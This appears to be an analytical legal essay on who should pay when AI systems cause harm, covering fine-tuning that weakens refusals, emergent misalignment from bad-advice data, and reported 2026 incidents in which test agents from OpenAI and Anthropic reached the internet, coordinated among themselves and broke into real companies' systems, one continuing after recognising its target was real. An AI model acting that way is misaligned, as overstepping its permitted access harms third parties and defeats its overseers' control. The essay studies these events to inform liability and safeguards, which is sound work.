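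### Harmless data, weaker refusals

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two models that already refused most harmful requests, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat. Some of their experiments used only harmless data from Alpaca or Dolly, which are common collections of ordinary instructions and answers, or from LLaVA-Instruct, which trains a model to follow instructions about images. Each model went through the data once. The researchers then gave it 330 harmful requests in 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited, such as malware and fraud. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share that received a 5, the most harmful grade.

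| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

In the first row, the number of answers with the worst grade rose from about 18 to about 105. Qi and colleagues suggest that new training may overwrite what the model learned in safety training, or that training it to be more helpful may work against training it to refuse. More aggressive training settings generally did more damage, so a careless firm can make the problem worse. But the problem also appeared in the table's Llama results, which came from Meta's recommended settings.

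These models are now old, but the problem persists. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that refusal rates for a later Llama model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fell to between about 61% and 66% after fine-tuning on OpenOrca, another collection of general instructions. Other models may be less affected, but no developer can now claim to be surprised by the effect. OpenAI has known about it since 2023, when Qi and colleagues sent the company their results before publishing them.

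The education company, by contrast, would not discover the damage to the safeguards in its normal work. It will test whether its tutor can do algebra, and the tutor probably can, since the models in the 2023 experiments remained good at ordinary tasks after fine-tuning.

A company that knew to look would find it quickly. If a model gives a seriously harmful answer to 16.1% of harmful requests, the chance of seeing at least one such answer in 20 independent attempts is

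1 − 0.839²⁰ ≈ 97%.

For the original Llama model, at 0.3%, the chance is about 6%. Twenty questions are far fewer than the 3,000 needed to find a mistake that happens once in 1,000 conversations. The twenty questions would have to cover several subjects, though, because the damage was consistently worse for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. A company that makes a tutor for teenagers might test only for sex and self-harm.

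The cheapest precaution may therefore be a one-paragraph warning from the developer that fine-tuning weakens refusals, with a set of test questions attached. A customer that received the warning and skipped the test would have a much weaker excuse. Without the warning, a court would have to decide whether a small education company should have learned of the risk from machine-learning papers.

Repairing the damage is harder than finding it. Qi and colleagues added examples of refusals to the Alpaca data. With 250 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of seriously harmful answers fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000, it was 22.1%, still four times the rate before fine-tuning. *RefusalGuard* describes a more elaborate method that tries to preserve the model's internal patterns associated with refusing during fine-tuning. It kept refusal rates high after training on both OpenOrca and a set of medical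 questions, and the model still did its new task well. But such a method protects the public only if the firm that runs the training uses it.

### Bad advice about cars, bad behaviour everywhere

Training data that contains mistakes can also cause harmful behavior unrelated to those mistakes. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer programming requests with code that contained security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code, but also behaved in toxic ways when asked about unrelated topics. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the code was secure, or when the data presented the insecure code as educational.

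Few businesses would train a customer-service model on insecure code, but many have files full of bad advice. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the result in GPT-4o and extended it to health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each field, the researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, with separate sets of correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on wrong answers in any of these fields caused significant, broad misbehaviour. Subtly wrong answers, which a business is more likely to miss, did slightly more harm than obviously wrong ones.

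In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the open model OLMo 3 7B gave acceptable answers more than 95% of the time before fine-tuning, but gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. The version trained on bad career advice did worst on questions about safety and harm, but it also gave misaligned answers about its worldview and everyday personal problems.

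A chain of garages might fine-tune a model on ten years of emails to customers, some of them wrong about brakes. The chain is better placed than the developer to find the errors, because it employs mechanics and the developer can't be expected to know the right advice for every car. It should also foresee that the model will give bad advice about brakes. But it would have little reason to expect the model to give dangerous advice to a customer who mentions that he is depressed. A developer that follows the research would expect this sort of thing. Since negligence depends on foresight, the chain might be liable for a crash but not for a suicide, even if the same emails caused both.

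Mixing ordinary chat into the fine-tuning data may be a remedy. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models fine-tuned on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or encouragement of extreme sports, with ordinary chat making up half of the training data. Five showed negligible misbehaviour outside their subject. The sixth, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on the financial advice, misbehaved 18% of the time (±8 percentage points). These were small models, and one failure in six is a lot for a safety measure. Still, ordinary chat costs very little, and a developer could easily recommend adding it, or add it automatically if it runs the training itself.

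### When the developer runs the training

Developers of hosted models often run the fine-tuning themselves. In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) describe the usual arrangement, in which the customer cleans up its data and uploads it, and the developer trains the model on its own computers. The customer pays one fee for the training and another each time it uses the fine-tuned model. CoCounsel, the legal tool behind the false quotations in *Farris*, was built through this kind of process. Lawyers, other specialists and engineers spent six months refining a set of about 30,000 legal questions to fine-tune it.

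The developer can screen the data, mix in examples of refusals, test the finished model and decline to serve one that fails. OpenAI was already screening customers' data in 2023, but screening does little to prevent accidental loss of safeguards, because a dataset such as Alpaca contains nothing for a filter to catch. Screening also requires inspecting data that may be confidential. Testing the finished model avoids both problems. The developer can write one set of harmful requests and run it on every customer's model, whereas thousands of customers would each have to write their own. The developer is therefore clearly the cheapest cost avoider for a general loss of refusals.

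A test by the developer won't catch everything. Someone who removes safeguards on purpose may be able to hide the change from a standard test, so testing protects better against accidents than against malice. Ramakrishnan adds that not every company that offers fine-tuning through an API will have the staff to monitor it. A model that passes a general test may also still be unsuitable for fifteen-year-olds. Qi and colleagues conclude that an education company should invest as much in safety as the original developer did, but cheapest-cost-avoider reasoning supports a smaller investment. Paying twice for the same test is pointless, and few education companies could afford it. The company should pay for tests that the developer can't do well, such as having teachers pose as students and try to get unsuitable responses from the AI tutor.

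Traynor limited liability to defects present when the product reached the market, but that limit does not help the developer much here. With hosted fine-tuning, the altered model is what reaches the market, and the developer made it on its own machines and charges for its use. The developer can reply that it was following the customer's instructions. But under the component-supplier doctrine, running the training looks like more substantial participation than Komatsu's sale of presses to Sharp. The developer's best answer is probably that its service is automatic and identical for everyone, so it took no part in any particular customer's design. A court might accept that, though the developer could just as easily have built a test into the service.

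### When the developer has published the weights

An open-weight developer can do none of this after release, and it can invoke Traynor's limit with more confidence. The model it published refused to help with fraud, and the education company's altered copy is a different model. Qi and colleagues thought that fine-tuning might break the causal link to the original developer, provided nobody could have used the original model to cause the same harm. Traynor reasoned similarly in *Trust*, inferring that the milk bottle was sound when it left Owens-Illinois.

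The victim has a good argument against the developer when fine-tuning weakens safeguards by accident. Meta's guide to Llama 2 suggested fine-tuning the model for custom products, so fine-tuning was a normal use. If safeguards fail under normal use, the weakness existed at release, even though nobody had yet seen a bad answer. A glassmaker that sold bottles for refilling would have trouble defending one that cracked the first time anyone refilled it. The argument fails when someone removes the safeguards on purpose, which licences commonly forbid. Deliberate removal may be just as foreseeable, but Traynor's rule covered only normal and proper use.

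Even in the accidental case, the victim might have to show that the developer could have built a model with more robust safeguards. Ramakrishnan writes that researchers are trying to develop such safeguards for open models but have not yet succeeded and may never do so. If he is right, the only safer alternatives are to host the model behind an API or not to release it. A court would then have to weigh those alternatives against the benefits of openness. Outside researchers can examine an open model in ways that an API does not allow, and open models may keep a few large companies from dominating the market. Most judges would rather not decide that question. They could much more easily find that the developer should have warned people about fine-tuning, since a warning costs almost nothing.

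Fake intimate images can result from deliberate modification. For example, a developer might publish an image model, which a stranger adapts to produce realistic nude pictures and then posts on a model-sharing website. Someone else uses the adapted version to make a fake picture of a colleague. The two people who meant to cause harm should pay, but the victim may never identify them, and they may have no money if she does.

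Williams and colleagues report that modified versions of open image models such as Stable Diffusion have helped people make more realistic deepfakes. They think it plausible that modified models were used to make at least some of the fake pornography in the news, but they don't know. Verified cases of harm from modified models of any kind were "surprisingly scarce" when they wrote in 2025. They suggest this may be because injuries are hard to trace to a particular modification, and because reporters describe what people did with an AI system but seldom ask which model it ran on. Modification itself is common. Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site, reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of which seemed to be altered versions of others, though that figure covers models of every kind and doesn't measure how many are abusive.

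The original developer had one good opportunity to prevent this, before release, when it could have removed sexual images from the training data or tested how easily others could adapt the model to produce them. After release, the sharing site is probably the cheapest cost avoider for anything posted there. Like Amazon in the hoverboard case, it did not make the dangerous product but can remove the listing, although anyone who has already downloaded the model keeps it. Williams and colleagues leave the regulation of such sites to future research. They mention a different approach in Britain, where the government proposed an offence covering AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material, which would apply to the adapted model but not the original.

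### Harm that nobody can trace

Missing evidence, as in the image case, is also a problem for developers' incentives. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to host a powerful model or publish its weights, and a criminal later uses the model in a cyberattack. If the developer hosted the model, its logs may record what the criminal asked for, but if it published the weights, Ramakrishnan points out, the victims will often struggle to prove that the attacker used this model and not another. Because victims must prove causation to win, the law gives the developer an incentive to choose the riskier form of release.

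This reward can be larger than it seems. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hosted model would cause $10 million of harm and victims could trace 80% of it, while the same model with open weights would cause $30 million and victims could trace 10%. If the developer pays for whatever harm victims can trace, it pays $8 million if it hosts the model and $3 million if it releases the weights, so releasing them saves it $5 million even though the harm triples.

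Strict liability would not correct this, because victims would still have to show which model hurt them. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence does somewhat better, because a developer that chooses the riskier release without a good reason is more likely to lose the cases that victims can bring. In the example, negligence helps only if it makes the developer much more likely to lose the few traceable cases.

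Courts sometimes relax the burden of proof when it would defeat a whole class of deserving victims. One of Ramakrishnan's examples is *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which Calabresi, by then a federal judge, ruled that a jury may infer that a negligent act caused an accident if the act was negligent because it raised the chance of that kind of accident. This rule would help a victim who can't prove that more testing would have prevented the harm, but only if the victim can identify the model involved.

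The closest precedent Ramakrishnan cites for that problem is the litigation over the drug DES. Victims often could not tell whose pills had injured them, so courts let them recover from manufacturers in proportion to market share. This approach fits open models poorly. The DES manufacturers all sold essentially the same drug, but one image model may be far easier to abuse than another, so a developer that had worked hard on safety would pay for its competitors' carelessness. It is also unclear what market share means for models that people download free and copy.

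Whether someone harmed by an open model can use products liability may depend on why the developer gave the model away. Ramakrishnan thinks a company that gives a model away to promote its other products might still qualify as a commercial distributor, while one with no commercial motive almost certainly would not. He warns against stretching the rules to cover such a developer. They would then presumably also cover a hobbyist who built the model into a free app, since products liability applies to everyone in the chain of distribution. He finds liability far less plausible for the hobbyist than for the developer. Cheapest-cost-avoider reasoning makes this less obvious, because if the app attracts people in distress, the hobbyist may be the only one who knows it. But strict liability would probably just stop hobbyists from sharing their work, and they could rarely pay a judgment anyway. Ordinary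 negligence, which would still apply to both the developer and the hobbyist, seems enough.

### Rules for the firm that does the fine-tuning

If victims often can't prove their cases, lawsuits won't give anyone enough reason to be careful, and regulation becomes more attractive. Williams and colleagues consider three approaches. Governments could regulate the firms that modify models, require the original developers to guard against harmful modifications, or pass no new rules and rely on tort law and voluntary guidance.

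Regulating those who modify models would target whoever caused the danger. But there are many thousands of them, including individuals and start-ups, and some could not afford to comply or would ignore the rules. Rules for developers would cover far fewer companies, most of them rich. Developers could check who their customers are, restrict certain kinds of fine-tuning, and leave a safety margin in their tests for later changes. But many of these measures are impractical for open models, and a developer could evade a ban on certain training data by setting up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning. A nervous developer might also forbid all modifications, or monitor its customers more closely than they would like.

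Williams and colleagues recommend guidance now for both developers and downstream firms. They also recommend that any regulation of developers require them to consider modifications. They would add rules for some downstream firms only if harm continues. Under the rules they sketch, a firm that modifies an already regulated model would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable if it had knowingly altered the safeguards significantly or had other reason to think the result might be too dangerous. Such reasons would include a warning from the developer or the use of a great deal of computing power, which the European Union also uses as a test for modified models.

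This seems sensible for the gravest risks, the proposal's main subject, but it would miss the education company. The company did not knowingly alter anything, and one pass through a modest set of homework answers takes little computing power. It would be covered only if the developer had warned it that the fine-tuning might create an unacceptable risk. The developer's warning therefore matters here too, because without it customers would be unaware of the risk and unregulated.

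Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, would put more responsibility on the firm that does the fine-tuning. She objects that the law treats fine-tuning as ordinary use of a model, when it changes what the model can do, how it behaves and what it is suitable for. She calls this "capability reconfiguration" and argues that liability should follow control over it. The firm would owe a duty of care throughout the process, be separately liable for its data, and have to disclose risks and keep records. It would also be liable for new capabilities that were objectively foreseeable, even if it had never thought about them.

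Zhang's proposal fits Traynor's limit well. If fine-tuning makes a new product, the firm that did it is the manufacturer, and the product was already defective when that firm put it on the market. The record-keeping requirement would also help with Ramakrishnan's problem, at least for firms that obey it. But control is an uncertain guide to liability when fine-tuning is hosted, because the customer controls the data and the developer controls nearly everything else. Courts applying an objective standard of foresight would also have to decide whose foresight counts. The garage chain is liable for the harm to the depressed customer if the test is what an expert in machine learning would have foreseen, but probably not if it is what a reasonable garage would have foreseen. Under the second test, the developer is the only party left that could have known.

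### A shield for certified developers

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes moving liability away from developers. Under his plan, the government would license private organisations to set safety standards, and developers could choose to join one. A developer that passed its yearly audit would be immune from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If a private organisation was too lax, the government could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose protection at once. Ball hopes this would discourage developers from all joining the most lenient organisation.

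He compares AI to electricity and the telephone. Someone swindled over the phone can't sue the phone company for it, and he thinks a developer can't pay for every misuse of intelligence, just as a power company can't pay for every misuse of electricity. He also worries that people will sue whichever defendant is richest. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built on models from Alibaba and the American developer Anthropic. If a firm used Manus in a way that injured someone, he argues, Anthropic would be the easiest target, however little it had to do with the harm.

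The comparison with the telephone is weaker for hosted fine-tuning, because a phone company does not retrain the telephone for each customer and has no inexpensive test to show which telephones have become more useful to swindlers. Traynor limited strict liability to proper use, which already excluded most misuse, so Ball's shield mainly adds protection from negligence claims.

Under the shield, a certified developer could still be liable if the education company's tutor gave a student dangerous advice he didn't ask for, because nobody would have misused the tutor. But if the student asked for help with fraud and got it, that would be misuse, and the developer would be immune. The distinction is odd, because the same failure to test the model allowed both harms. The developer would then have a reason to run the test only if its private regulator required it. Ball would also consider a softer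 version, in which courts presume that a certified developer took reasonable care but let the victim prove otherwise. That would suit this case better, because the victim could point to the missing test.

Ball is especially worried about open models. He argues that because a developer can always protect a hosted model better than an open one, any kind of liability would in practice amount to strict liability for releasing weights. This goes too far, because negligence depends on whether a precaution was worth its burden, including the lost benefits of openness, and a developer is not negligent merely because a safer option existed. In a footnote, Ball accepts that open developers cannot guarantee many of the safeguards he wants, because others can remove them. He thought in 2025 that the benefits of the most advanced open models probably outweighed the added risk, but that this could change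 with later models. His plan would allow separate standards for open models. Those standards would have to deal mostly with what a developer does before release, such as fine-tuning the model on ordinary data to see how much of its safety training survives.

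## AI agents that broke into other companies' systems

An AI agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, to carry out long tasks without a person approving each step. An agent can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot usually does harm through someone who believes or follows its answers. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' computers during tests of hacking ability. The developers were running the agents themselves, so there was no separate deployer to blame.

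### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must find a weakness in software and use it to retrieve a hidden answer. Developers run such tests to learn how dangerous a model is and which safeguards it needs. OpenAI therefore gave the agents fewer safeguards than its customers get, and tried to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got online anyway, and in the second week of July they broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face in search of solutions to the tasks. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

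The research institute METR found that roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face over six days and about 1,200 exchanged messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Many already had the right answers but kept going because they wrongly expected OpenAI's grading program to check how they had found them. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

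The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took some private data. Dubach (2026) reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that they reached five customer datasets and some internal credentials, but that Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes to any software it had shipped. OpenAI (2026) added in an update to its first disclosure that the agents had also used four accounts on other services.

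OpenAI could have prevented this cheaply. It already used software to monitor models' written reasoning for signs of trouble in much of its other internal work, but not in these tests. OpenAI later found that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. In a separate test, the standard ChatGPT instructions and surrounding software made the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. OpenAI also had some warning, because one of its teams had seen an agent leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May. But the people who handled a related outage in July didn't know how much the agents were communicating.

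### Anthropic's models and three companies

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three incidents, the earliest in April. In each, Anthropic had asked a Claude model to capture a secret from another machine in a fictional scenario, and had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access. The model did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

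In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and accessed a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software on a public site for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it, including one that belonged to a security company. An internal research model broke into a third company's application, then concluded that the company was real and stopped. Anthropic had reached two of the three companies when it published its account, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

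Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. That is fair for a model that had been unintentionally misinformed about where it was, but less fair for Opus 4.7, which recognised that its target was real and carried on.

Irregular could also have prevented the harm, since either company could have checked the internet connection before the tests or watched the logs during them. Each might have left this to the other, much as the two bystanders on opposite riverbanks might each leave the rescue to the other. The victims might also have done more, since Claude needed only basic hacking techniques. But it costs far less for two companies to check one connection than for every company on the internet to prepare for a test it knows nothing about. Anthropic decided to approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible, which seems right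 because it wrote the instructions and knew what its models could do.

More disclosures followed. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during testing in May, that Anthropic's count has risen to four, and that OpenAI's agents also broke into an Australian government health portal.

### The same agent in a customer's hands

Now suppose a customer is running the agent. A furniture retailer rents it, connects its own tools and asks it to collect delivery prices from twelve freight companies overnight. To save time, an employee also gives it the logins for all the retailer's suppliers, which the job does not require. One freight company doesn't publish its prices, so the agent breaks into that company's database. It also uses one of the logins to search a supplier's confidential files.

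The developer and the retailer could each have done something about every part of this:

| Failure | The developer could | The retailer could | Cheaper avoider |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks in because it can't find a price | Train it to stop and report failure | Tell it that a missing price is acceptable | Developer |
| The agent uses logins it doesn't need | Make limited access the default | Withhold the logins | Retailer |
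| The agent strays to sites unrelated to the job | Block outside sites until a customer allows them | List the sites the job requires | Both together |
| Nobody notices the intrusion | Run an automatic monitor | Have an employee watch overnight | Developer, if it hosts the model |

Training is the developer's job because it protects the targets of every customer's agent at once. After the July incidents, OpenAI expanded the training that rewards models for recognising broken tasks and stopping safely. The retailer's instruction would cost nothing and might well help, but each customer would have to think of adding it. Anthropic's research model, the newest of the three, was the only one that stopped when it recognised a real target, though Anthropic cautions that three incidents prove little about newer models.

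The retailer can withhold the supplier logins in a few minutes, and only the retailer knows which ones the job needs. The developer could suggest limited permissions, but it can't tell whether an agent that opens a supplier's files is stealing them or doing its work. Nor can it tell whether a break-in is authorized. A security firm may have a client's permission to attack the client's network, and only the firm can tell the developer so. The retailer should therefore set the scope of the task, which can take very little effort. Anthropic thought Claude probably wouldn't have gone online at all if its instructions had clearly stated which systems were part of the test.

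Both the developer and the retailer are needed to limit which websites the agent can visit. The developer can build a block that is on by default, and the retailer can supply the list of permitted sites. A retailer that switches the block off to save time should bear more of the blame if the agent then gets into a hospital's network. The block would not have protected this freight company, though, because its site would have been on the list.

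The developer of a hosted model is better placed than the retailer to monitor it because, as with testing for hosted fine-tuning, it can build one system for all its customers. It can also read the model's reasoning, which it may not show to customers in full. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind its most severe internal alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. To respond as quickly at night, the retailer would have to pay someone to stay awake, which would defeat the purpose of the agent. With open weights, the developer can't monitor the model, so the retailer or the company hosting the model for it would have to. This will matter more as open models improve, and OpenAI expects them to reach comparable hacking abilities soon.

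The hundredfold improvement that OpenAI measured may not carry over to the retailer, because it came from ChatGPT's instructions and software, which a customer may replace with its own. The developer should tell customers this, since they could easily assume that the agent will behave as well in their product as it does in ChatGPT.

Even if the full improvement did carry over, it would not be enough for a widely used agent. Say, with invented figures, that 1% of difficult tasks would end in an attempted break-in without the safeguards, and 0.01% with them. Across 10,000 difficult tasks, the chance of at least one attempt is still

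1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A large developer's customers might give its agents that many tasks in a morning. It is therefore still worthwhile for the retailer to limit what the agent can reach, even if the developer has taken its own precautions. A court that found both firms careless would have to divide the loss between them.

### Who "accesses" a computer?

The freight company might first turn to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which carries criminal penalties and lets some victims sue. It applies to whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, considered who counts as accessing a computer when an AI agent does the work.

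The case, *Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI*, concerned an assistant in Perplexity's web browser that can shop on Amazon for its user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it. In March a lower court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon while the lawsuit continued.

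The Ninth Circuit lifted that order. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's finding that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Only a person can violate the statute, and the judges decided that the person accessing Amazon was the user, not Perplexity. They also worried that a broader reading could expose ordinary people to criminal charges for using an AI browser. The digital-rights group EFF, which supported Perplexity in court, notes that the judges did not think the company had enough control over the assistant, even though it used information from customers' Amazon accounts to direct it. The court rejected a further request from Amazon in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), so the ruling stands while the case continues in the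 lower court.

The ruling leaves open who is responsible when an agent works differently. Ropes & Gray thinks the answer could change if the agent contacts another company's servers directly instead of through a user's device. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, expects courts to look more closely at how much a provider does for its users. He writes that at some "undefined and currently invisible line", the provider will become the one who acts. The judges also declined to say whether Perplexity could avoid liability in tort.

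In the furniture example, the retailer would probably be the one accessing the freight company's database if the agent ran in its own browser. But the employee asked only for prices and never intended a break-in, so the hacking law might not apply to the retailer or the developer. The July tests raise the same problem more simply, because OpenAI ran the agents on its own systems and there was no user. If any person accessed Hugging Face, it was OpenAI, but nobody there had intended the access. As the Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) reported in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing in September that current law makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for hacking that no human intended.

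The court's test is also a poor guide to who could have prevented the harm, because it depends heavily on whose computer sends the request. Ropes & Gray tells AI companies that designs in which the user's device sends the request are less likely to raise problems under the hacking law. A developer could follow that advice and move the legal risk onto its customers without making its agent safer. Tort law is more promising, because what a company could foresee and prevent matters directly in a negligence case.

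### Strict liability or negligence?

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants strict liability for harm from advanced AI. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, forthcoming in the *Oregon Law Review*, he argues that courts should treat training and deploying such systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that traditionally includes blasting with explosives. His main objection to negligence is that a court will look for a specific precaution the developer failed to take, and is unlikely to ask whether the developer should have built the model at all. Nobody yet knows how to make an advanced model reliably safe, so a developer may take every precaution a court would recognise and still release a dangerous model.

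Ramakrishnan defends negligence, partly because it takes better account of the benefits that a developer creates but isn't paid for. Suppose a new agent is worth $100 million to the public, the developer earns $30 million of that, and the agent does $50 million of harm despite all reasonable care. Releasing it is worthwhile, but under strict liability the developer would lose $20 million by doing so and would hold it back. Under negligence, the developer would owe nothing and release it. Weil's concern arises if the harm is $150 million. The release would then do more harm than good, but a careful developer would still profit from it under negligence, unless a court would call the release itself careless.

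Ramakrishnan's point is clearest with open models. Hugging Face's security team used open-source models to reconstruct the July attack, and a company that gives away its models' weights earns nothing directly from such uses.

Hugging Face's own claim would face another obstacle, because negligence law seldom covers purely financial losses, and the cost of investigating and cleaning up after an intrusion is mostly that kind of loss. Ramakrishnan thinks courts should instead compensate economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong, and breaking into a company's servers surely qualifies.

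He would also make carelessness easier to prove, with a "behavioral malfunction" rule adapted from products liability. If a model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly fell short of the safe performance people are entitled to expect, the victim's case could go to the jury without further evidence of carelessness. The developer could then try to show the jury that it had been careful.

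This would give Hugging Face roughly what *Escola* gave the waitress, who also could not know what had gone wrong inside the company. It has the same weakness, which is that the victim can hardly refute the developer's evidence that it took care. Weil's rule avoids the argument about care, but the victim still has to show whose model caused the damage.

OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period covers the attack but not late May, when OpenAI's staff first saw signs of trouble. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed those earlier signs itself. They would hardly matter under strict liability, but in a negligence case they would be some of the best evidence against the company, because they bear on what it should have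 foreseen.

A malfunction rule is harder to apply when a customer runs the agent. The break-in at the freight company looks like a malfunction, since nobody asked for it. But if the retailer had wrongly told the agent that the freight company's database was a simulation, the developer would argue that its model had done what the customer asked, relying on the customer's false information. Anthropic would gain nothing by making that argument about its own models, because it also wrote the instructions. When two firms are involved, a jury would need evidence of the instructions and permissions before it could infer that the developer, rather than the customer, was careless.

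The two sides also disagree about testing. Strict liability gives a developer a reason to look for dangers early, because the developer must pay for accidents whether or not it knew about the dangers that caused them. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) makes the same case for liability in general. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits may instead discourage developers from investigating poorly understood risks. Under negligence, a worrying test result can become proof that the developer knew of the danger. Skipping an obvious test could also be negligent, but a developer may still be tempted not to test for a risk so new that no court would expect anyone to test for it.

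Under strict liability, a developer does not have to worry that its own tests will be used to prove it was careless, but the rule does less to encourage disclosure. Anthropic found its three incidents by searching its own records. The two affected companies it had been in contact with by the time it published its account had not known about them. If Anthropic had not looked, or had kept quiet, those companies might never have known to sue, whether the standard was strict liability or negligence.

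Because no company could pay for a catastrophe, Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to one, even if the developer was not malicious or reckless. OpenAI itself called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". Suppose such an intrusion did $5 million of damage and had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost of the disaster is $100 million, so the developer might owe $105 million instead of $5 million. This would give developers a much stronger reason to prevent such intrusions, but also to hide them. A court could reduce the award for a company that reported the intrusion itself. It would also have to estimate the chance of disaster, which nobody knows how to do with any confidence.

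Ramakrishnan concludes that lawsuits alone are inadequate and that government or independent experts must make sure developers investigate their risks before anyone is hurt. Such oversight is probably the better way to get intrusions disclosed, because an inspector can find one that the victim has not noticed. But it doesn't settle who should pay for the intrusion. The case for making developers strictly liable is stronger in the July incidents than in the furniture example, because whoever runs a dangerous test in-house controls nearly everything about it, unlike a developer whose customer hands out every login in the building.

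Some proposals for strict liability would ignore the customer's role. The Future of Life Institute's *Strict Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026) would make developers of the most capable models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, without proof of a defect, and exempt deployers and integrators. A developer that released its weights would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes caused by altered copies. Exempting deployers may be sensible for catastrophes, since no furniture retailer could pay for one. But the exemption would also cover a power company that gave an agent control of its network without any limits, even though the company might be by far the cheapest cost avoider.

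### Laws for developers, users or both

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars any defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from raising the crudest defence, that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law therefore applies to the agent's developer, a firm that fine-tuned the agent, and the retailer. Air Canada had similarly suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

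The law creates no new liability, however, and leaves other defences in place. The developer and the retailer can each still argue that it could not have foreseen the break-in, or that the other was more at fault. This fits cheapest-cost-avoider reasoning well because both arguments, unlike blaming the agent itself, concern what a company could have known and done.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, a federal bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would fill the gap that Ohm described. It would amend the hacking law to make both developers and operators liable, in criminal as well as civil cases. According to 葉, a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and failed to take reasonable precautions. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.

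OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its agents could hack, since it was testing their ability to do so. Its liability would depend on whether its precautions were reasonable, and leaving the monitor off would count against it. The retailer would probably escape liability, because the employee who handed over the supplier logins did not know that the agent would hack anyone. That is close to the right result for the break-in at the freight company, because better training and monitoring by the developer were the cheaper precautions. But the test gives the wrong result when a customer's careless permissions let an agent do most of the damage, because a customer that never thinks about the risk is less likely to be liable than one that does.

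The criminal penalties are also severe for a developer that was merely careless. Murphy says executives could go to prison. Ordinary damages already give companies a reason to pay for precautions, and the threat of prison might make developers withdraw useful security tools that attackers can also use.

Graham reported that Hawley and Murphy introduced the bill at the start of October. Hawley had promoted it at a Senate hearing the day before. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described his position as at odds with much of his party and the White House. Like the AI LEAD Act, the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

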